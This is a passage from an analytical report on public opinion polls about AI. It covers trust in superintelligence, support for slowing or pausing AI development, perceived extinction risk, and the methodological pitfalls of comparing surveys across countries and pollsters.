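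| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses people's knowledge and abilities on nearly all tasks | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The total for AGI is a point lower than the sum of its parts because of rounding. At least 11% of respondents trusted narrow AI but not superintelligence (51 − 40), and the true share could be larger if some trusted superintelligence but not narrow AI. Almost all of the decline was in the "somewhat" column. The "very much" share hardly changed, perhaps because enthusiasts trust all AI, or because some respondents gave the same answer for every form.

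*Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025), an article for the Canadian publication Policy Magazine, explains the decline by saying that the advanced terms "evoke dystopian visions of machines beyond human control". That is plausible, but the survey did not ask respondents what the terms brought to mind. People might also distrust superintelligence because it sounds like marketing, because they expect it to make mistakes, because they don't trust the companies that would own it, or because they find it odd to trust something that does not exist.

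The descriptions contain little about control. Only the one for narrow AI relates to it, by stating that such systems cannot operate independently. If many people had found this reassuring, narrow AI should have scored well above AI overall, which had no such statement, but it scored one point lower. Perhaps most respondents already think of AI as a tool for particular jobs, so they learned nothing new from the description.

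"Trust" is an awkward measure of the fear of losing control because it can mean confidence that a system will be accurate or that it will obey. A superintelligent system would presumably know more than today's chatbots, so respondents thinking about accuracy have a reason to trust it more, while those thinking about obedience have a reason to trust it less. The 40% figure reflects both effects, along with any effect of the word "super". Ipsos gave everyone the label and the description together, so its figures can't separate the label's effect from the description's. An experiment could do so by giving one randomly chosen group the full item and another the same description without a name.

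The magazine article also describes the survey results imprecisely, which exaggerates some contrasts. It says that 84% of people are "deeply concerned" about online privacy, but that figure combines the 37% who were very concerned with the 47% who were only somewhat concerned. It attributes high trust in AI to "the Middle East and Africa", though Ipsos polled no Middle Eastern country in 2025. It also puts trust in Western Europe below one-third, when the figure for the four European countries was 41%. The article uses "control" in more than one sense, too. After the remark about machines beyond human control, Hampson and colleagues warn of an "erosion of perceived control", meaning people's sense that they cannot opt out of AI or understand how it influences them.

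People respond much less favourably when asked whether anyone should build superintelligence than when asked whether they would trust it. In Public First's 2024 polling, only 21% of British adults thought that trying to create one was a good idea. This result is older and from a single country, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40% in the Ipsos survey. But the wording probably matters too, because "somewhat" trusting a hypothetical machine is a weaker commitment than approving of the attempt to build it. Low awareness may help to explain why opinions on the subject are so sensitive to wording. In 2024, two in five British adults said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence.

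## Asking whether AI development should slow down

Pollsters ask three kinds of question about the speed of AI development, and news reports often treat the answers as interchangeable. In some questions, respondents judge the current pace, such as whether AI is moving too fast. In others, they state a preference, such as whether development should slow down, pause or stop. A few questions involve a trade-off, such as whether the respondent's own country should slow down if other countries do not.

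A headline that most people want AI to slow down may be based on a question that never mentioned slowing down, such as whether AI is moving too fast. A nurse who thinks hospitals are adopting AI before anyone has tested it properly could answer yes and still want research to continue at full speed, with better testing. If she does want a slowdown, she might want it only if China slows down too.

### The Politico item on slowing down

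In its September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked about pace as well as the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents in all six countries chose between two positions, which news outlets paraphrase roughly as follows:

- AI is already good enough, and its development should slow down or pause to reduce the risks.
- Developers should go on building more powerful AI because of the benefits it could bring.

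Vesti.az reports that 45.1% to 50.8% of respondents chose the cautious position, depending on the country, and 30.6% to 39.8% chose more powerful AI. Caution led in all six countries by at least 5.3 points, but its highest share was only a slim majority. In the United States, 48% chose caution and 31% chose more powerful AI. Americans were at or near the bottom of the six in support for more powerful AI, although most of the leading AI companies are based in their country.

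The outlets disagree about what the cautious position was. Vesti.az writes that development should be "slowed", while The Express Tribune and Landymore write that it should be "paused". The Express Tribune also sums up the result as support for "slowing" AI. But a pause means that nobody builds a more powerful system for a while, whereas a slowdown could mean a new model every year instead of every few months. Support of 48% would be high for a step as drastic as a pause, but rather low for a slowdown, since most people in the country tell other pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

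Each position also combines a policy with a reason, and many people might accept one without the other. Someone with a sick child might think AI is nowhere near good enough because it hasn't found a cure, and still want companies to proceed more carefully. Someone else might want to keep building because of China but expect no great benefits. People who are happy with today's chatbots and see no need for more capable ones could choose the cautious position because AI is "good enough", with little thought of danger.

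The word "risks" is also broad. Respondents could have taken it to mean job losses, deepfakes or the end of humanity, so the 48% does not measure how many people want a pause to prevent a catastrophe.

Many respondents may have found both reasons convincing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about AI that matches or exceeds human experts. Majorities considered its benefits a good reason to develop it and its risks a good reason not to. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so at least some people accepted both arguments. In the Politico poll, such people had to decide which argument mattered more, and some of the 21% of Americans who chose neither position may have been unable to.

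Attaching reasons to a policy doesn't always change how people answer. It made little difference in YouGov's 2023 experiment on a six-month pause, but respondents there were still supporting or opposing a single policy. In the Politico poll, people who liked the policy but disliked the reason given for it had no suitable answer to choose.

### From "too fast" to "stop"

From September 24 to 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about the pace of AI development. Fortune reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". These answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of the three. That presumably includes people with no real opinion, and "about right" is an easy choice for someone who has never thought about the question.

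In the Politico poll, conducted less than two weeks earlier, 48% of Americans wanted a slowdown or pause, 16 points below the share in the AP-NORC poll who said AI is moving too fast. Much of that gap could come from the 21% who chose neither position in the Politico poll, so it doesn't show that 16% of Americans think AI is moving too fast but don't want to do anything about it. Among those who chose a position, 61% wanted a slowdown or pause (48 ÷ 79), which is close to the AP-NORC figure. The two polls also drew their samples differently, and only AP-NORC offered a middle answer, "about right".

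AP-NORC's results by party give some idea of what people mean by "too fast". Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose that answer. Yet similar shares of both parties considered it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control, so different levels of concern about control can't easily explain the gap. The parties did disagree about environmental harm and competition with other countries, which are more likely explanations. Democrats may also be expressing distrust of President Trump, who opposes a slowdown.

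An earlier YouGov poll for *The Economist* produced an even higher figure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, while 51% were pessimistic about its effects on society. So at least 20% thought AI was moving too fast but did not describe themselves as pessimistic. They may expect AI to turn out well if people get more time to adapt.

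The figures of 71% in May and 64% in September come from two organizations with different samples and methods, so the gap doesn't show that concern fell. A week of alarming warnings from inside the industry also came between the two surveys, and if it had any effect, it should have raised the figure.

Some questions about the speed of AI development measure what people expected rather than whether they think the pace is too fast. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, an answer that could come from people who welcome the pace as well as people who fear it.

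By contrast, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, separates slowing AI development from stopping it, and reports that Americans want only to slow it. Saying that AI is developing "too fast" therefore does not necessarily mean supporting a ban. CBS News also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, a fear quite close to loss of control, yet they still prefer slower development to a complete halt. This result makes it more important to know whether Public First's respondents saw the word "slow" or "pause", since a person who wants AI to slow down might reject a pause as too close to stopping.

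Support for caution was highest on a question whose wording made fast development sound careless. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll in which 77% thought companies should take their time with AI and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Naming a drawback for both options is better than naming none, but few people will choose the option that accepts mistakes. The two figures add up to 100%, so no respondents are recorded as having no opinion.

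The table compares the American results. All of them are from one country, and several of the wordings are paraphrases from news reports.

| Poll | Kind of question | Cautious answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* and YouGov, May 2026 | Judgment | 71% too fast | Not reported by Tech Newsday |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Judgment | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
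| Politico, September 2026 | Preference, with reasons | 48% slow down or pause | 31% keep building |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Preference | Slow development but do not stop it | No percentages in the headline result |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Preference, with costs | 77% slowly, even if breakthroughs come later | 23% quickly, even with mistakes |
| Politico, September 2026 | Trade-off | 43% accept falling behind for safer AI | 37% accept risk to stay ahead |

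### If other countries carry on

The last row of the table comes from a separate Politico poll question that mentioned foreign competition. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% of Americans would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that was necessary to make the systems safer, while 37% would accept the risks so that the country can lead.

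Caution led by 17 points on the item about slowing down (48% to 31%) but by only 6 points on the trade-off item. Foreign competition therefore seems to weaken support for caution without reversing it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition, because the items differed in other ways. The trade-off item offered safer systems, which is more attractive than reducing risks, and it did not mention a pause or the claim that AI is already good enough.

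The trade-off item also leaves out a worry of many supporters of a race, that if another country builds a dangerous system first, Americans could be harmed even if the United States had slowed down. Respondents who believe this must either reject the premise that falling behind makes Americans safer or answer as if it were true. Respondents also could not say that their country should slow down if its rivals agree to do the same, which may be the most common view among people who follow the subject closely.

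The split among Trump voters on this item is less certain. Vesti.az reports that 44% of them favored slowing development and 40% thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even at additional risk. But Landymore gives the same 40% as the share of Trump voters who wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits, so Vesti.az may have attached the figure to the wrong question. If it did not, Trump voters were only 3 points more willing than Americans in general to accept additional risk to avoid falling behind. That would be surprising, because AP-NORC found Republicans more likely than Democrats to consider competition with China highly important.

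On the slow-down item itself, the figures for the two groups of voters are clearer:

| American voters in 2024 | Slow down or pause | Keep building |
|---|---|---|
| Harris voters | 58% | 28% |
| Trump voters | 44% | 40% |

Slightly more Trump voters wanted caution than wanted to keep building, even though Trump argues that a slowdown would help China. But the subgroup was perhaps several hundred people, so the 4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

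Other evidence suggests that most Americans put other concerns ahead of beating China. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". But AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them important, so finding out what people would give up requires a trade-off question.

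### Evidence from outside Europe and North America

All six countries in the Politico poll are in Europe or North America. Comparable questions from other regions are hard to find, and none of the closest questions in the large recurring surveys mentions pace. GZERO Media reports that many respondents in Public First's 15-country survey, which included India, Nigeria and Brazil, put "AI development" high on their list of worries. Those answers may not be about pace, since a person can also worry about AI development because their own country has too little of it.

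An experiment on regulation comes closer to asking whether AI development should slow down. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In this conjoint experiment, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals, chose the one they preferred and rated both. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

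Because the features vary at random, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Across all seven countries, proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals that put innovation first, winning about 56% of the time rather than 44%. Some pairs probably had the same goal in both proposals, which pulls both figures toward 50%. When safety was paired against innovation, it would therefore have won about six times in ten, a clear but not overwhelming preference.

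The preference for putting safety before innovation was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if people had no preference. Yet China was among the countries with the highest support for regulating AI. People can strongly favor regulation without clearly wanting safety to come before innovation, so it would be wrong to count support for regulation as support for slowing down.

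Even respondents who preferred safety did not necessarily want a slowdown. A rule that companies must test their products could delay a release by a week or by years. The proposals also concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and respondents may never have thought about how fast companies build more powerful systems. On average, respondents rated even the innovation-first proposals above the midpoint of the scale, so many who chose safety would apparently have accepted the alternative.

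In the experiment, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. If these preferences also apply to the pace of AI development, a joint slowdown would have the least public appeal in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most. That inference is uncertain because respondents were choosing who should write the rules, not whether their country should slow down alone.

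### Do the same people fear extinction and want a slowdown?

In the Politico poll, the same respondents in six countries answered questions about both extinction and the pace of AI development, so it is natural to compare the results.

| Answer | Range across six countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 55% to 65% | 63% |
| Very low risk or none | 22% to 33% | 22% |
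| AI development should slow down or pause | 45.1% to 50.8% | 48% |
| Developers should build more powerful AI | 30.6% to 39.8% | 31% |

Many people fear that AI could destroy humanity, and the survey totals alone can't establish how many of them want to slow it down. Most of them may want this, but the totals could also be the same if most did not. For the American figures, the table below gives the smallest and largest possible overlap between the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk and the 48% who wanted caution.

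| Share of Americans who | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk and want caution | 11% | 48% |
| See at least a moderate risk but do not choose caution | 52% | 15% |
| Do not report such a risk but want caution | 37% | 0% |
| Do neither | 0% | 37% |

Both columns match the published totals exactly. With the largest possible overlap, everyone who wanted a slowdown or pause also reported at least a moderate risk of extinction. With the smallest, more than three-quarters of them (37 ÷ 48) did not, and must have chosen caution for some other reason. The true overlap is almost certainly in between, but the totals don't show where. Whatever the overlap, at least 15% of Americans reported a moderate risk or worse but did not choose to slow down or pause.

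Among Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted caution, so at least 28% gave both answers (70 + 58 − 100). Among Trump voters, the minimum is only 4% (60 + 44 − 100). Harris voters were more likely to give each answer, which fits the idea that seeing a risk leads people to want a slowdown. But the difference could also arise because more Harris voters distrust technology companies or dislike whatever the Trump administration promotes.

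Lundgren and Tallberg offer better evidence of a connection because they compared individuals. Respondents had a stronger preference for safety over innovation if they considered AI risky, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. The smallest overlap in the American table therefore seems unlikely. But "risky" in their survey didn't necessarily mean capable of ending humanity, and the result doesn't show how many of Public First's respondents both feared extinction and wanted a slowdown.

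Public First could settle the matter by publishing a table that breaks down the answers on pace by the answers on extinction. The Argument made a similar breakdown in the poll that Jain describes and found that most voters who thought extinction likely did not rank AI as a top issue. A table for the six countries would show how many people want to slow AI down while seeing hardly any risk of extinction, and how many think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity but want companies to keep building it.

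## Why figures from different countries and surveys are hard to compare

Poushter and colleagues reported that about 35% of Indian adults told Pew in early 2025 that they had heard nothing at all about AI. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed Indians for Google that autumn, only 6% said they didn't know anything at all about it. In Nigeria, the figures were 32% and 5%. People were learning about AI quickly, but hardly quickly enough to explain these differences. A more likely reason is that Pew interviewed people in person, while Ipsos surveyed them online.

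Ipsos asked how much people knew about AI, while Pew asked how much they had heard about it, but this difference makes the gap harder to explain. Anyone who has heard nothing about AI also knows nothing about it. If both surveys had sampled the same population, Ipsos should have found at least as many people who knew nothing as Pew found who had heard nothing, but it found far fewer. At the other end of the scale, 39% of Ipsos's Indian respondents said they knew a lot about AI, while 14% of Pew's said they had heard a lot.

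### Who the pollsters reach

Ipsos discloses that all 1,000 Indian respondents to its 2026 AI Monitor belonged to NCCS A, and calls them "affluent online consumers". NCCS A is the top group in a classification that Indian market researchers use, which ranks households by the education of their main earner and the durable goods they own. The headline of a press release on the survey attributes the views to "Indians", although the release quotes the head of Ipsos's Indian business, Suresh Ramalingam, as saying that they are those of a "higher socio economic class" and "more urban centric" (Ipsos, 2026).

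People who cite the data can easily leave out this qualification. According to Stanford HAI, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country Ipsos surveyed. If Ipsos recruited in the same way in both years, it measured that rise only among well-off Indians with internet access, and the data don't show whether other Indians became more nervous too.

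Survey results can depend on how much respondents use the internet, because internet use is correlated with opinions about AI. In every country in Pew's 2025 survey, people who were online almost constantly were more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and they were generally also more likely to be mainly excited about it. In Poland, 68% of these constant users had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of everyone else. The figure for all Poles was 34%, so about one in five must have been constant users (0.19 × 68 + 0.81 × 26 ≈ 34). If half the members of an online panel were constant users, the figure would have been 47%, even if everyone gave the same answer.

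Interviewing 10,000 people from the same panel instead of 1,000 cuts the chance error from about 3 percentage points to 1, but the sample still has too many constant users.

It isn't clear whether online samples overstate or understate concern about catastrophe. Heavy internet users are more excited about AI in general, but in YouGov's 2023 American poll, frequent users of AI tools were also much more likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity. An online survey could therefore understate general unease about AI while overstating fear of extinction.

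Sampling probably does not explain the whole difference between richer and poorer countries. In the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, people in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more positive about it, and Melbourne Business School reports that this holds after controlling for age and education. But such controls can only compare people who took the survey, so an educated Nigerian who belongs to an online panel may still differ from one who doesn't.

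Pew's face-to-face interviews are a better check. In Pew's data, 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans, so Indians do seem less worried. The interviews give less support to the idea that Indians are enthusiastic about AI. Only 16% of Pew's Indian respondents were more excited than concerned, and adding the 39% who felt both equally brings the total to 55%, whereas 79% of Ipsos's Indian respondents in the 2026 AI Monitor said AI products made them excited.

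### Awareness filters

Suppose 70% of a country's adults have heard of AI, and 60% of those are worried about it. A pollster who uses an awareness filter, asking only people who have heard of AI whether they are worried, may report that 60% are worried. Those people make up 42% of all adults (0.70 × 0.60). The filter excluded the other 30% of adults, and anywhere from none to all of them might have said they were worried, so the share for the whole country could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

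Suppose that in a neighboring country 95% of adults have heard of AI and half of those are worried. The neighbor looks less worried in the published figures, at 50% against 60%. But as a share of all adults, at least 47.5% are worried there, compared with 42% in the first country.

Asking only people who have heard of AI whether they worry about it can also produce a false trend. Suppose half of a country's adults have heard of AI this year, and 60% of them are worried. Two years later, another 30% of adults have heard of it, but only 30% of these newcomers are worried, and nobody else has changed their mind. The published figure falls from 60% to 49% ((30 + 9) ÷ 80), although the share of all adults who have heard of AI and worry about it has risen from 30% to 39%.

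This could well happen in the Gallup World Poll, because Gallup intends to repeat its questions and, according to Lau and Nugroho, wants to track how awareness of AI spreads. The filter could also distort comparisons among the 37 countries for which Diego-Rosell reports optimism, since awareness of AI varies by country.

The filter may also exclude people who use AI. In Gallup's test interviews, some South Africans called every kind of AI "ChatGPT". Someone who uses ChatGPT every week but doesn't know the term "AI" could say they have never heard of AI, and then would not be asked any of the questions about it.

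Leaving out the filter also creates a problem. Pew asked all respondents how they felt about AI, so its results for Kenya include the feelings of many people who had never heard of it. Neither choice is wrong, but figures from filtered and unfiltered surveys should not be ranked together.

### Agreeing, choosing the middle and not answering

People in different countries use answer scales differently. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than students in the United States and Canada, and that American students were the most likely to choose the ends. In a 2006 study of students in 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that the tendency to agree with statements also varied between countries.

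Pew's data only partly fit the first finding. The share who were "equally concerned and excited" about AI was 61% in South Korea and 55% in Japan, but it was also 53% in Germany. It was 34% in Israel and 35% in Turkey. Some of this must be real ambivalence, but the survey can't distinguish it from a habit of choosing the middle answer.

A habit of choosing the middle of the scale would strongly affect the headline figure from the Politico question on extinction, which included everyone who chose "moderate" or above. If Public First asked the question in Japan or South Korea, such a habit could produce a large majority who "see a real risk" even if respondents were not especially alarmed.

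A tendency to agree with any statement is easier to correct for when a survey includes statements that point in opposite directions. In Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, 79% of Indian respondents said AI products made them excited and 63% said they made them nervous, so at least 42% agreed with both. People who agree with everything raise both figures equally, so they cancel out when the nervous share is subtracted from the excited share. The difference is +16 points for India and −36 for North America. Yes-saying alone cannot explain the gap between these results, though it may have inflated both of India's percentages considerably.

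The share of people who give no answer varies by country and, in some countries, by age. The three answers to Pew's question on concern and excitement add up to 98% or 99% in the United States, Germany and Japan, but only 80% in Nigeria and 74% in India. The 19% of Indians who were mainly concerned are about 26% of those who answered (19 ÷ 74). Poushter and colleagues note that in India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey, people aged 50 and over were less likely than adults under 35 to answer a question on how much they had heard about AI.

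Undecided respondents are just as important in Europe. In 2026 the polling company Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries about AI. According to Social Europe, an online magazine, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said its effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But many continental Europeans didn't take a side on AI's merits:

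| Country | Neutral or "don't know" |
|---|---|
| Hungary | 45% |
| Italy | 45% |
| France | 44% |
| Poland | 43% |
| Germany | 41% |

A rough calculation suggests that counting only people who took a side could narrow the gap between Americans and continental Europeans from 15 percentage points to 6. If 43% of all continental Europeans took no side, the 35% who were negative would be 61% of those who took a side (35 ÷ 57). Social Europe gives no comparable figure for Americans, but if 25% of them took no side, the 50% who were negative would be 67% of those who took a side (50 ÷ 75).

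Social Europe interprets the neutral answers as a sign that these publics are undecided. That is true of people who said "don't know", but someone who answered "neutral" may have concluded that AI's benefits and harms cancel out. Merging the two answers hides how many people gave each.

Other surveys also show a contrast between English-speaking countries and continental Europe, but less clearly. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports the same contrast. In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 46% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were mainly concerned, compared with 37% in the nine European Union countries. Yet Italy, at 50%, was level with the United States and well above Britain's 39%. Italians were therefore among the most concerned people in Pew's survey, even though nearly half of them were neutral or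 undecided in Mandate's. Pew asked how the growing use of AI made people feel, and people can feel uneasy about something without having a firm opinion on its merits.

### What translation can change

Like "serious crime" in the Danish question, many terms used to describe catastrophic AI risk can make survey results hard to compare. A German translator could render "risk" as *Risiko* or as the more alarming *Gefahr* (danger). "Extinction" could become *Aussterben*, which suggests a species dying out, or *Auslöschung*, which suggests that something wipes it out. French *contrôle* and German *Kontrolle* can mean either inspection or command, so a question about "human control of AI" might make some respondents think of safety checks.

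Translation can change the meaning of a survey answer, as news coverage of the Politico poll shows. The top answer on the extinction question was "almost certain", which Vesti.az translated into Russian as *pochti neizbezhnyi*, or "almost inevitable". The meanings differ because people can still prevent something that is almost certain on present trends, but not something inevitable. This was a journalist's translation, so it affected readers, not respondents, but Public First also had to translate the phrase into French, German and Spanish for the survey itself.

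It is still unclear how much such choices change the results for AI questions. Gallup's test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom covered what people understood by "AI" and found that an abstract definition confused participants. Lau and Nugroho do not discuss words such as "extinction" or "control". Gallup's final definition names different tools in different countries, so respondents hear different examples just before they describe their feelings. Gallup plans to check whether the definition "produces comparable responses across diverse settings".

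Even a perfect translation may not make the answers comparable. In Harzing's study, students chose the middle of the scale more often when they filled in a questionnaire in English than when they used their native language. A pollster could measure the effect of language on AI items by recruiting bilingual people in a country such as Singapore and giving a random half the English version and the other half a translation. If the two groups differed by 10 points on a question about extinction, a gap of that size between countries surveyed in those languages would be weak evidence of a real difference in concern.

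### Medians, averages and populations

Once the national figures are in, analysts often combine them into one number, and there are several ways to do it. Take three invented countries:

| Country | Population | Share worried about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 60% |
| B | 90 million | 50% |
| C | 900 million | 20% |

Suppose 60% of people in Country A, 50% in Country B and 20% in Country C are worried about catastrophic AI risk, and the countries have 1%, 9% and 90% of the combined population. The median is 50%, and the simple average is 43% ((60 + 50 + 20) ÷ 3). Weighting by population gives 23% (0.01 × 60 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.90 × 20 = 23.1). A journalist could use the same data to report that half, about two-fifths or under a quarter are worried. The weighted figure is the share of all people in the three countries who are worried, while the median and simple average describe a typical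 country.

The median can also stay the same when opinion in one country changes a lot. If worry in Country C fell from 20% to 5%, the median would still be 50%, while the weighted figure would drop below 10%.

Pew summarizes results across countries by reporting the median. In 2025, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34% across 25 countries, and the simple average of the national figures was 35%. Weighting those figures by approximate population lowers the average to about 29%, largely because two-fifths of the people in these countries live in India, where the share was only 19%. But the weighted average depends heavily on the Indian survey, in which a quarter of respondents didn't answer the question.

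Ipsos gives every country equal weight in its averages, so in the 2026 AI Monitor, Ireland counts as much as India, which has well over 200 times as many people. Ipsos warns that its average is not meant as a total result, yet Stanford HAI presents the 2025 averages as what people think "globally". These averages don't represent the world's population or, given who is in the Indian sample, the population of the countries surveyed.

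Averages are even harder to interpret when they combine different questions, as the group averages in Ready Research's polling database do. In August 2025, only 13 of the database's 1,785 questions were in the group on concern about extinction or catastrophic risk. Those 13 came from 10 countries and three organizations, and their average was 49.2%. The group on general feelings about AI had 161 questions from 37 countries.

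The 13 questions probably use far fewer than 13 different wordings. Another group in the database, on international governance of AI, has 10 questions from 10 countries but only two organizations. This suggests that Ready Research counts a question once for each country where a pollster asked it. If so, a single nine-country survey like the British government's could supply nine of the 13 entries and largely determine the average.

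The average also doesn't show how much the individual results vary. All 13 could be close to 49%, or nine could be at 40% and four at 70% ((9 × 40 + 4 × 70) ÷ 13 ≈ 49.2). In the first case, about half of people would express concern whichever question they were asked. In the second, the wording or the country would make a difference of 30 points.

Elsewhere in the same database, three questions on concern about extinction, all from one country, average 54%. Five questions on whether people perceive an extinction risk, from two countries, average 28.2%. Someone could therefore quote 28%, 49% or 54% from the same source as the level of public fear of extinction. The figures differ because of which questions Ready Research grouped together, which countries they covered and which answers counted as agreement.

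### Which countries pollsters have covered

Most AI opinion research covers a small part of the world. Dreksler and colleagues describe the Global South as "starkly underrepresented in the AI survey corpus" and warn against applying findings from North America and Europe to other regions. Among the multi-country surveys listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated January 2024), the Deltapoll survey for the British government stands out for focusing specifically on AI safety.

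The table shows where the main multi-country surveys have asked about extinction, loss of control and pace. National polls may fill some of the gaps. The table leaves out two Ipsos items that covered 30 or more countries, because one is about disruption from rogue AI within a single year and the other is only about weapons.

| Region | Extinction | Loss of human control | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
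| United States and Canada | Politico, British government, YouGov | British government, Public First | Politico |
| Western Europe | Politico, British government, YouGov | British government, Public First | Politico |
| Central and Eastern Europe | None | Public First (Poland) | None |
| Japan, Singapore and South Korea | British government | British government, Public First (not South Korea) | None |
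| China | None | None | None |
| South and Southeast Asia, apart from Singapore | None | Public First (India, Indonesia, Vietnam) | None |
| Latin America | None | Public First (Brazil, Mexico) | None |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | None | Public First (Nigeria, South Africa) | None |
| Middle East and North Africa | None | None | None |
| Australia | YouGov | None | None |

Public First's 15-country survey is the only source for countries that aren't rich, except Poland, which it also covers. Its evidence is thin because GZERO Media gives neither the exact wording nor a figure for any one country. Fear of losing control could therefore have been widespread in Canada and rare in Vietnam.

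The closest evidence on how fast people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa want AI to develop comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which people chose between prioritizing safety and prioritizing innovation. Ready Research's database had six questions on a six-month pause in AI development, but they came from only two countries.

The six countries in the Politico poll have about 650 million people, or 8% of the world's population. Adding the other countries where the British government or YouGov asked about extinction brings the total to roughly 920 million, or about one person in nine worldwide. None of these three surveys covered India or China, which together have three times as many people.

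## Why the largest series leave catastrophe out

Gallup, Pew, Ipsos and the Lloyd's Register Foundation do not appear to have explained publicly why their main AI questions leave out extinction and loss of human control. Any explanation has to be inferred from their published aims, some test results, the names of partners and a few details about how they run their surveys.

The largest series have broad stated aims. Gallup set out to measure awareness, use and attitudes. According to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew wants to understand how people use AI and how they feel it will affect them and society. Researchers with those aims would naturally start with chatbots, jobs and feelings, but the aims don't rule out catastrophe, since human extinction would affect society.

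The table separates what the organizations have put on record from what outsiders can only infer.

| Possible explanation | On record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Test interviews | Gallup rewrote questions that confused people or oversimplified their views | The changes moved the questionnaire toward present-day use |
| Continuity | Gallup and Pew value repeating the same wording | They avoid new subjects to protect old trends |
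| Cost | Gallup asks its core questions in every country | Catastrophe lost out to other subjects |
| Sponsorship | Microsoft, KPMG and Google each took part in a large survey | A sponsor kept catastrophe off the questionnaire |
| Opinions people do not hold | Gallup skips people who have not heard of AI | Pollsters doubt that people can answer questions about catastrophe |
| Low salience | Gallup says its World Poll covers the world's most important issues | Pollsters think the public cares too little about catastrophe |

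### What Gallup learned from 48 interviews

Gallup has published the most useful evidence, an account in which Lau and Nugroho describe draft questions as well as final ones. In late 2025, local interviewers went through the drafts with 48 people, including both users and nonusers of AI. Lau and Nugroho mention no draft about extinction or loss of control, so the interviews don't show that such a question failed, but they help explain why the final questions are mostly about today's AI.

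The interviewers first asked participants what AI meant to them. Most talked about chatbots, and they often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems that businesses use to make predictions. This complicates questions about catastrophe, because a person who thinks of AI as a program that helps with homework may take "Could AI end humanity?" as a question about that program. A pollster could first describe a far more capable kind of AI, but the description would take up interview time and need its own testing.

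Gallup also tried an abstract definition, that AI "enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking", but dropped it because it confused participants. That definition would have covered future systems as well as present ones, while the final one describes things people can already open on their phones. However, Gallup was testing how to define a technology, and a question about a disaster might be easier to understand because "everyone dies" is concrete.

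Another draft asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried when they thought about the future. Participants objected to having to choose. An Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant was worried about jobs for people starting their careers but not about their own job. As Lau and Nugroho describe them, the yes-or-no questions that replaced it no longer ask people to think about the future.

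That change went further than the problem required. Gallup could have kept asking about the future, with separate questions about hope and worry. Participants had also given more thoughtful answers to the draft question than to other general questions about AI, so they were evidently willing to think ahead.

Gallup's World Poll still covers the future to some extent, because it measures the impact people expect AI to have. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists its other measures as awareness, frequency of use, emotional response and trust. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that the trust question covers only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information, though trust can also involve whether AI is safe and likely to act in people's interests. A question about safety or about acting in people's interests would come closer to the subject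 of loss of control than the question about accuracy does.

The interviews also led Gallup to add finer steps at the top of its scale for how often people use AI. The draft's top answer, "daily", grouped people who used AI once a day with people who used it many times a day, although the two groups felt very differently about it.

### Keeping the trend intact

A survey series is valuable largely because pollsters ask the same questions each time. If Ipsos replaced "products and services using artificial intelligence" with "advanced AI" after five yearly waves of its AI Monitor, nobody could tell whether a rise in nervousness was due to a change in public opinion or to the new wording.

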